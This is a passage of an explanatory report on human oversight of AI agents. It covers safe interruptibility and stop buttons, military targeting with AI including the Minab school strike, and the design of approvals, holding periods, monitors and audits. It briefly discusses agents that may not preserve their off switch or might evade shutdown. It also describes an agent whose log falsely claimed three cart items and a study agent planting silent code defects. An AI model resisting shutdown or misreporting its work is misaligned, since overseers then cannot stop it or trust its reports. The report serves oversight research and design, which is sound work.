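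Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and keep it out of what the robot learns about the task. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. One common rule, Q-learning, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Another, Sarsa, adds the value of the action the robot actually takes next. If a person forces the robot to go inside, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the trip's value because of that forced action, while Q-learning ignores it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run the agent acts as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible unless it learns from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

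The proof requires the button to fail sometimes, though less and less often as training goes on, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same situation may never explore enough to learn its task. Under one schedule that the proof allows, with its constant set to 1, the button works only about 93% of the time after a million steps. If a company installs a button that always works, it loses the guarantee that the agent will learn the task properly.

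The proof for Q-learning also requires that the agent can return to every situation and try again, which isn't true of an agent that can delete the only copy of a file. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning method can easily be made safe to interrupt. Their example is policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of actions. Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods of that kind. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to groups of agents, where interruptions can change what the whole group learns.

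The main objection is that a robot indifferent to its stop button has no reason to keep the button working. If the robot acts as if nobody will ever press the button, it has no reason to avoid it, but it also has no reason to steer around the button's cable or report that the button is broken.

Companies can rely less on the agent's incentives by putting the off switch where the agent can't reach it, for instance on another machine for which it has no credentials. This is harder for the most capable systems, which run on many computers at once. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. If the authorisation had to be renewed regularly, the system would stop if nobody renewed it. The think tank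 acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the technology into all of them.

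## Does human approval work in military targeting?

Armed forces put most of their human supervision before the launch because nobody can undo a missile strike. They specify who approves what in far more detail than most companies do. These procedures didn't prevent American missiles from hitting a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on that country.

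### From a detection to a strike

American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation. In deliberate targeting, analysts build a file on what a possible target is, who uses it and what a strike would achieve. Other analysts vet the file by checking whether the intelligence is correct. Staff then ask whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. A commander approves a ranked list, planners match each target with a weapon and a time, and a crew fires. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

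In dynamic targeting, staff have to do the same work in hours or minutes. If a drone spots a missile launcher on a road, staff have to identify it, follow it, get approval and strike before it drives off.

A person can refuse a target when vetting its file, approving the target list or ordering the launch, but these checks catch different errors. A crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away can't see what is there. Only someone who looks at recent evidence about a building can find out that it has become a school.

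AI mostly does the early work, such as combining images and reports and identifying possible targets. If a person then approves each strike, the system meets the strict definition of having a human in the loop, even if that person knows little about the target.

### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

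The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank potential targets and time the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it.

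Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will break off the attack or ask the operator for input. The limit on time and area works like the cap on the invoice agent's payments. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

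Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop. One of his examples is a future missile that a commander authorises and an operator launches where radio contact is impossible. The missile then finds its target by image recognition, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts the authorisation and the launch as human judgement, but the commander and operator supervise only the plan, not the choice of the individual target.

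Campaigners and many governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" in United Nations debates, but no treaty defines it. Article 36, the British organisation that introduced it in 2013, wanted users to have reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and a chance to intervene in time. The US government has consistently opposed the phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't have, let alone unguided ones.

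Nobody controls an artillery shell in flight, but it lands roughly where the gunner aimed it. A weapon that selects its own target can hit something its operator never considered, so the comparison with shells doesn't settle how much control it needs.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping a phrase that was already ambiguous in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) called the same phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

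Neither phrase specifies how much time a person needs. The directive comes closest when it defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Applying that definition involves the same comparison nuclear regulators make between the time available and the time required, but the directive sets no margin between the two.

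The US is stricter about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy, which Horowitz quotes, it commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using these weapons.

### When there is no time to ask

A ship under missile attack can't wait for a person to approve every shot. Suppose ten missiles approach at 300 metres per second and the ship detects them 15 kilometres away. They arrive after 50 seconds, which leaves an operator at most 5 seconds per missile.

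The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980, has an automatic mode. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls the gun directly and switches to the automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can handle. Directive 3000.09 exempts such defences from the senior review if an operator supervises them, they target objects rather than people, and they are protecting bases or crewed vessels from "time-critical or saturation attacks".

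Requiring approval doesn't help much when the person has almost no time and little independent information. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Deliberate strikes on buildings leave more time for human checks because the target doesn't move. Waiting a day to check again usually does the attacker little harm. The main exception is the start of a war, when a commander may want to hit everything at once before the enemy disperses, but even then staff can check fixed targets beforehand. Mobile launchers are harder because waiting may let one escape and fire, while striking quickly may kill people in an ordinary lorry mistaken for a launcher.

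### Reported approval times in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The outlets also reported that the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

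If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target is male catches the error when a woman now uses a militant's phone, but not when the system has confused two men with the same name. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something else.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules.

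These accounts conflict more over what the software did than over the reviews. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure, and both could be accurate. Logs of review times and of how many targets analysts rejected would help show how closely they checked targets, but outsiders don't have those logs.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the war on Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the American software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had reviewed the targets in parallel for all 24 hours, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

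Those figures measure the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing *Washington Post* reporting, says that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. If 20 analysts had checked 1,000 targets over three weeks, working ten hours a day, they would have had more than four hours for each. The public accounts don't give the real staffing or preparation time, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the actual review time.

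However, a correct target file can go out of date during long preparation. If one target in a hundred is out of date, a list of 1,000 contains ten wrong targets, and reviewers who catch nine still approve one.

### The school in Minab

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in Iran and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

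The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that the wall separating them was built some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017.

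Early on, officials played down the role of AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible, and that officials thought human error was more likely to blame than new technology. Human error had led to a mistaken US strike before, in 1999, when aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old one.

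In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this had contributed directly to the strike.

Bloomberg's September investigation also cited over-reliance on AI and staffing cuts, including at an office that works to protect civilians. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had over-relied on Maven by expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on targets, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying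 flaws in the intelligence.

Palantir may be right about what it had agreed to provide. But if the staff left the check to Maven, while Palantir, Maven's maker, considered it the staff's job, possibly nobody was doing it. People may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, which is not quite the usual automation bias.

Most of these explanations are compatible. They begin with an outdated file and give different reasons why nobody corrected it. The two accounts of warnings are harder to reconcile. In one, people ignored the software's warning, and in the other, they waited for a warning that didn't come. Both could be true if they concern different software or different kinds of warning. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI, but in the findings he summarises, AI is one cause among several.

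According to 凤凰网, an American analyst noticed in 2019, more than six years before the strike, that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, and the warning apparently never reached anyone who could take the site off the list. Slowing the strikes to one an hour would not have helped unless someone had used the time to look for newer evidence.

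It would also be unfair to blame the officer who gave final approval if nobody had shown them the 2019 note. It is unclear whether anyone did, because the findings are still secret. KEYT, a local station that carries CNN's reporting, says that lawmakers believe a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and that Central Command has held it since. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, describe a July demand for its release. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November.

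Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. It covers only weapons, so it seems to leave out a platform like Maven when Maven only helps people choose targets. A missile that flies to a site people have selected isn't an autonomous weapon either. The directive's senior reviews examine whether a weapon does what its commander intends, and the missiles in Minab apparently went where someone had sent them.

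### Can a supplier insist on human control?

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. According to The New York Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't create targets directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

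By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The weapons restriction Anthropic wanted was stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

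Courts have disagreed about the government's response. A federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

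The government's concern is reasonable, because a commander can't depend on software that a supplier might alter or withdraw during an operation, and elected governments rather than companies should decide how to wage war. But the supplier may know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes, which is a good reason to let it set conditions before it sells. Enforcing them is harder. If Amodei couldn't find out whether Claude had helped to select a school as a target, Anthropic would also struggle to find out whether someone had built Claude into an autonomous weapon. Closer monitoring would help, but it would also give Anthropic more of the influence that the court treated as a risk.

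### What the US and China said in November 2026

Governments have also made promises to each other about human control. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

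Bessent did not explain what it means for a person to be "involved" or which operations count as major. A person can be involved by approving each target, by approving a whole campaign, or by switching on a weapon that then selects its own targets. The attack on Iran would meet his description, since people decided to launch it, and so would the strike on the school.

The agreement also seems to be only verbal. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi had already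 called for this at the White House in September.

Xinhua's list of the written results of that September visit, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but nothing about human control of weapons. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the November agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI during the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

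An earlier commitment was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections, but it identifies the decision it covers. A similar statement about conventional strikes would have to specify whether a person approves the target, the launch or only the overall operation. Compliance would still be hard to check, because inspectors can't tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the strike or what evidence that person saw.

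## Where should the human decision be placed so that errors are caught before they do damage?

An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site in Minab had changed, but the warning apparently never reached anyone who could take it off the target list. A company that supervises an AI agent makes a similar mistake if it asks for approval from someone who can refuse but lacks the evidence to judge whether they should. The company has to choose which decisions a person makes, when, and with what information, and each choice catches some errors and misses others.

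### Approving the plan

If the overseer approves the whole plan before the agent starts, she makes one decision instead of dozens, and a mistake she finds has not yet done harm.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, did six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking a trip. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither.

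Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put two transactions into a single step, so that the agent made only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But in the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. This is another example of the false alarm problem, because people looking for errors will sometimes change what was right.

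For the trip, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% of the participants who could edit the plan but not step in later got the right trip, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could step in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step, such as the forged account number.

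Checkpoints during the work are a compromise between checking every step and checking only at the end. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes all of them without an error only 36% of the time, and a mistake in step 3 can spoil the 17 that follow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time people spend checking, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In their experiment, 48 people supervised agents both with these checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

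The model includes only time, so an error in a draft and an error in a bank transfer would count the same if both took ten minutes to redo. A company should therefore add a checkpoint before any step that it can't redo at all.

### Approving only what nobody can undo

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental system in which an agent that uses a web browser asks for a person's approval before taking actions that can't be undone. Its developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always is, so a person must approve it. Clicking a button may be, so a language model decides whether to ask. The agent has to ask before it acts because a person can't prevent an irreversible action that has already happened.

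Judging which actions can be undone is hard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for full reversal. Someone must have recorded the previous state completely, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A contract leak fails the third condition, so it can't be fully reversed even with good backups.

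Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. About 62% fell into the lowest class, which covers actions that only read data, and 21% into the highest, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were higher than the draft. A company that adopts such a list should check the entries for the tools it uses.

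They also replayed recorded runs of an older Claude model to see when their gate would have required approval. It would have done so before all 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. The 11 extra cases arose because the gate treats visiting a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have produced 1,904 approval prompts and the simpler rule 1,895, so the gate didn't reduce the number of prompts. Nobody answered the prompts, so the replay can't show how many attacks people would have refused.

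### Letting the system ask when it is unsure

Under escalation, the agent works alone and refers only doubtful cases to a person. How much work this saves depends on how well the system can identify those cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by just 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. Over 1,000 cases, the first system would need 96 more reviews, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

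An agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one won't report any doubt, so some of the triggers for human review have to come from outside the agent. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm that reads the record of an agent's activity, combines several kinds of warning sign into a running risk score, and alerts a person when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is calibrated to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. That makes the overseer's workload predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of errors.

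For known dangers, a plain rule works better than either. The company can require a person's decision whenever a supplier's account number changes, whether or not anything seems suspicious to the agent.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies. In one, a participant asked an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

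The researchers then designed a new display, which listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant screenshot. Twelve employees of a technology company used both the old and new displays to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. When they recognised a wrong answer, it took them 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. But their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

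One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. With 12 participants the numbers are rough, but a tidier version of the same mistaken record seems unlikely to help anyone find the mistake.

Access to better evidence isn't enough if people have to think to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes planted a "silent" defect, one that the supplied tests didn't detect. The participants could read the code and run any test, and the researchers had told them that the supplied tests covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed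 the defect.

The company should look up the information the bookkeeper needs to check a supplier's new account number. Her screen could show the new number next to the one in the bank's records that the company has paid for six years, along with the supplier's telephone number from the original contract. The telephone number on the invoice can't be relied on because the forger may answer it.

A second approver is worth having if she sees different information from the first. Suppose two bookkeepers each catch 40% of forgeries. If their misses were unrelated, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, would get past both. If the second looks at the same screen and catches only 10% of what the first missed, 54% get through, only slightly fewer than the 60% that one bookkeeper would miss. It would be better for one to check the invoice against the order and the other to call the supplier. Mitchell and colleagues propose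 a second review for consequential actions and a rule that nobody should approve work from which they benefit, but they haven't tested either idea.

### How long should a holding period be?

A holding period gives a person time to cancel an action before it goes ahead. It suits actions that are hard to reverse, usually right and not urgent. The period has to be long enough for nearly every reviewer to finish, not just the typical one.

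Suppose reviewers take a median of 20 minutes from the moment a payment appears on their screen to a decision, with a log standard deviation (σ) of 0.8. About two thirds of reviews then take between 9 and 45 minutes. The lognormal formula used earlier for the chance of acting in time gives the delay needed:

holding period = median × e^(z × σ)

Here z is the point on a bell curve below which the desired share of reviews falls. For 99%, z is 2.33, so the company needs 20 × e^(2.33 × 0.8), or about 129 minutes.

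| Holding period | Reviews finished in time |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 69% |
| 60 minutes | 92% |
| 90 minutes | 97% |
| 129 minutes | 99% |
| 237 minutes | 99.9% |

Slow reviews account for most of the delay. If the company halved the median review time to 10 minutes, it would need a 64-minute hold to cover 99% of reviews. If it kept the median and halved σ to 0.4, it would need only 51 minutes. So it should find out why some reviews take so long. The cause may be simple, such as a supplier who doesn't answer the phone. The company could also give the reviewer a button that extends the hold. The standard hold would then only have to cover the time she needs to notice a problem and press the button.

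The holding period should run only while someone is there to review. A 129-minute hold that starts at 4:30 pm on a Friday ends at 6:39 pm, when the office is empty, and forgers know this. A longer hold also doesn't improve the reviewer's judgement. If the bookkeeper recognises 40% of forgeries, even an endless hold stops only 40% of them. Because the payment goes out if she does nothing, a hold is the wrong choice where one missed forgery could close the company. Those payments need prior approval, so that a forgotten request causes nothing worse than a late payment.

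### When waiting is the greater danger

Delay is unacceptable when waiting is likely to do more harm than the check would prevent. An intruder in a company's network, for example, can copy its files during a two-hour hold. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a network-defence agent that may isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, because somebody can restore both, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a login. With every action it proposes, the agent must supply a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it.

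Even a reversible action can do harm. Cutting off the wrong server can stop a hospital's work until someone corrects the mistake, so the system first tries each measure on a simulated copy of the network. If both waiting and acting can do permanent damage within seconds, no approval process will help, and people have to set the rule beforehand, as they do for circuit breakers on stock exchanges.

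### Releasing in stages and checking afterwards

Actions that need neither approval nor a hold can still be reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged execution where they can. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before any destructive change so the system can restore the old version. It notes that a snapshot cannot undo effects outside the system, and recommends that a person approve any that are irreversible.

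Restoring a snapshot can itself do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to undo an agent's edit, they also erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the two versions worked if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to sort out overlapping changes. Similarly, a bookkeeper who resets a ledger to Monday's version to remove an agent's errors also deletes the genuine payments recorded on Tuesday.

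Staged release limits how far a fault can spread before anyone sees it. If the agent has to update the bank details of 40 suppliers, it could update two and wait until both confirm that a small payment has arrived. A fault that affects every record will show up in those two. If only one of the 40 records is affected, there is a 95% chance that it isn't one of those two.

Later audits can also miss rare errors. If 1% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If one in 2,000 is wrong, the chance is 14%. Audits are therefore good at finding repeated faults but likely to miss a single forgery, unless the auditor deliberately picks large or unusual payments.

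They are also slow. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent system in daily use whose most troublesome failures produced plausible output and took people between 13 hours and 60 days to discover. An automated observer now searches daily for the patterns found so far, but it recognised none of the four incidents its developers had held back to test it. People still had to find the new kinds of failure. An audit after 60 days is too late to recover a transfer that the bank could recall for only 30 minutes, but it can prevent the next bad transfer.

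The auditor shouldn't rely on the agent's summaries of its work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing them with the raw logs of its actions. But a log can be wrong too, as it was for the pizza order, so the auditor should also check the result, for example by comparing the payments with the bank statement.

### Testing vigilance with planted errors

The company needs to know whether people are still paying attention, whichever decisions it gives them. Airports have had this problem for decades. A screener may look at X-ray images of baggage for years without seeing a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they come to expect none.

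Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require this by law to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of people who watched radar screens and inspected factory goods.

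Planting test items measures performance fairly well, provided there is enough data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* advises airports to combine many results before judging anyone, and to use a large library of representative items. If a bookkeeper handles 40 invoices a day and one in 100 is a planted forgery, she sees two forgeries a week. After 50 weeks she has seen 100, and if she has caught 40 of them, her true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 31% to 50%. Results accumulate faster across a team, so a company can assess the whole team long before it can fairly judge one person.

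The planted items also have to look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners examined a representative sample of projected images, and 24% had visible artefacts. A screener who learns to recognise the artefacts will score well on the test without getting better at detecting real bombs. A forged invoice that the IT department made quickly could have the same flaw.

It is harder to show that planted threats make people better at finding real ones, because too few real bombs pass through airports to measure how often screeners miss them. An improvement is plausible, since planted threats give screeners more targets to find and regular feedback, which their job otherwise lacks. The programming experiment offers some indirect evidence. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed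 rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase.

The same experiment suggests that the effect of a single warning wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, those who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't. If planted errors do keep people alert, they probably have to come regularly. The company must also make sure that approving a planted invoice can't lead to a real payment.

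### Making the work bearable

People who check a machine's output all day get bored and check badly. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only about 2% at first, then faster. Breaks generally help in tasks that demand attention.

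In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearly defined role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a contribution that mattered and contact with colleagues. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations but didn't test them in the workshops.

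For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, besides teaching, every tutor reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. In the ninth week they got a new interface that let them filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and message students. They liked the filter and the sharing, but still doubted that their work had any effect. The researchers concluded that no interface can make up for overseers' corrections not visibly reaching the system.

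The study measured how eight people felt about the work but did not measure how many errors they caught, and making the work more enjoyable can make errors harder to catch. Tutors used the filter to choose the conversations they found most stimulating. This makes the job more pleasant, but an auditor who picks the interesting cases no longer has a random sample and may miss faults in the dull ones.

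Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that make an overseer think before she approves. She might have to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or the system might hide its recommendation until she asks for it. The rotation they recommend could include versions of the same task with and without AI, which would also let overseers practice their skills. Employers would drop targets that reward frequent approval.

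These are still proposals for AI agents. They draw on research in other fields, where results have been mixed. Making people record their own view first is a well-known form of friction, but it didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. A company that already plants errors can test the ideas cheaply. It could add the extra question for half its staff, then compare how many planted forgeries and genuine invoices each half rejects.

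### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

The table sorts six actions of the company's invoice agent by whether anyone can undo them, how much is at stake and how long a person has to step in.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Size | Time available | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a bill under a cost category | Yes, fully | Small | Weeks, until the accounts close | Later audit |
| Suspend payments to a supplier after a suspicious email | Yes, though a bill may be late | Usually small | Perhaps minutes before the next payment | Act at once, later audit |
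| Pay 300 euros to a known account | Perhaps, if the bank recalls it | Small, but many such payments add up | 30 minutes | Automatic safeguard: 500 euros an hour |
| Pay 6,000 euros to a known account, due next week | Perhaps, if the bank recalls it | Medium | Several days before payment, 30 minutes after | Holding period: 129 minutes of office time |
| Replace a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment, starting with 48,000 euros | Unknown | Prior approval, after a call to the supplier |
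| Email a supplier's contract to an outsider | No | Possibly very large | None | Automatic safeguard: block |

The forged invoice works only if the account number is changed, so the bookkeeper approves that change as well as the payment. Otherwise the forger could send eight bills for 6,000 euros each and hope that she doesn't stop them before the holding periods end. The agent must not be able to change the number on its own, because then a "known account" in the table could be one she never approved.

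The 500-euro limit applies to the hourly total of all payments that go out without a hold or an approval. A limit on each payment would be easy to get around, because 48,000 euros could be split into 100 payments of 480 euros. Under the hourly limit, those payments would take more than four days, and somebody would probably notice.

The agent is blocked from sending contracts to outsiders because paying bills never requires it. Irreversible actions should usually go to a person for approval, but here a request would only give the bookkeeper another chance to approve something by mistake. If the agent's job changes and it needs to send contracts, the block should become an approval step. The choices in the other rows also depend on circumstances. If the bank stopped recalling transfers, the company would have no time to correct a mistake after a payment and might want to hold the 300-euro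 bills as well.

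## What do laws require, and can people do what they require?

The company in the invoice example can choose these arrangements freely, because few laws dictate how a business supervises its own payments. Lawmakers have mostly regulated systems that make decisions about people or could injure them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, or serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment and policing. The European Commission confirms that the rules also apply to AI agents.

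The EU AI Act's high-risk category leaves out some systems with high-stakes goals. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes ranking job applicants but not paying a company's bills, so an agent that could empty the company's bank account is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act also exempts military systems.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's main article on oversight. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

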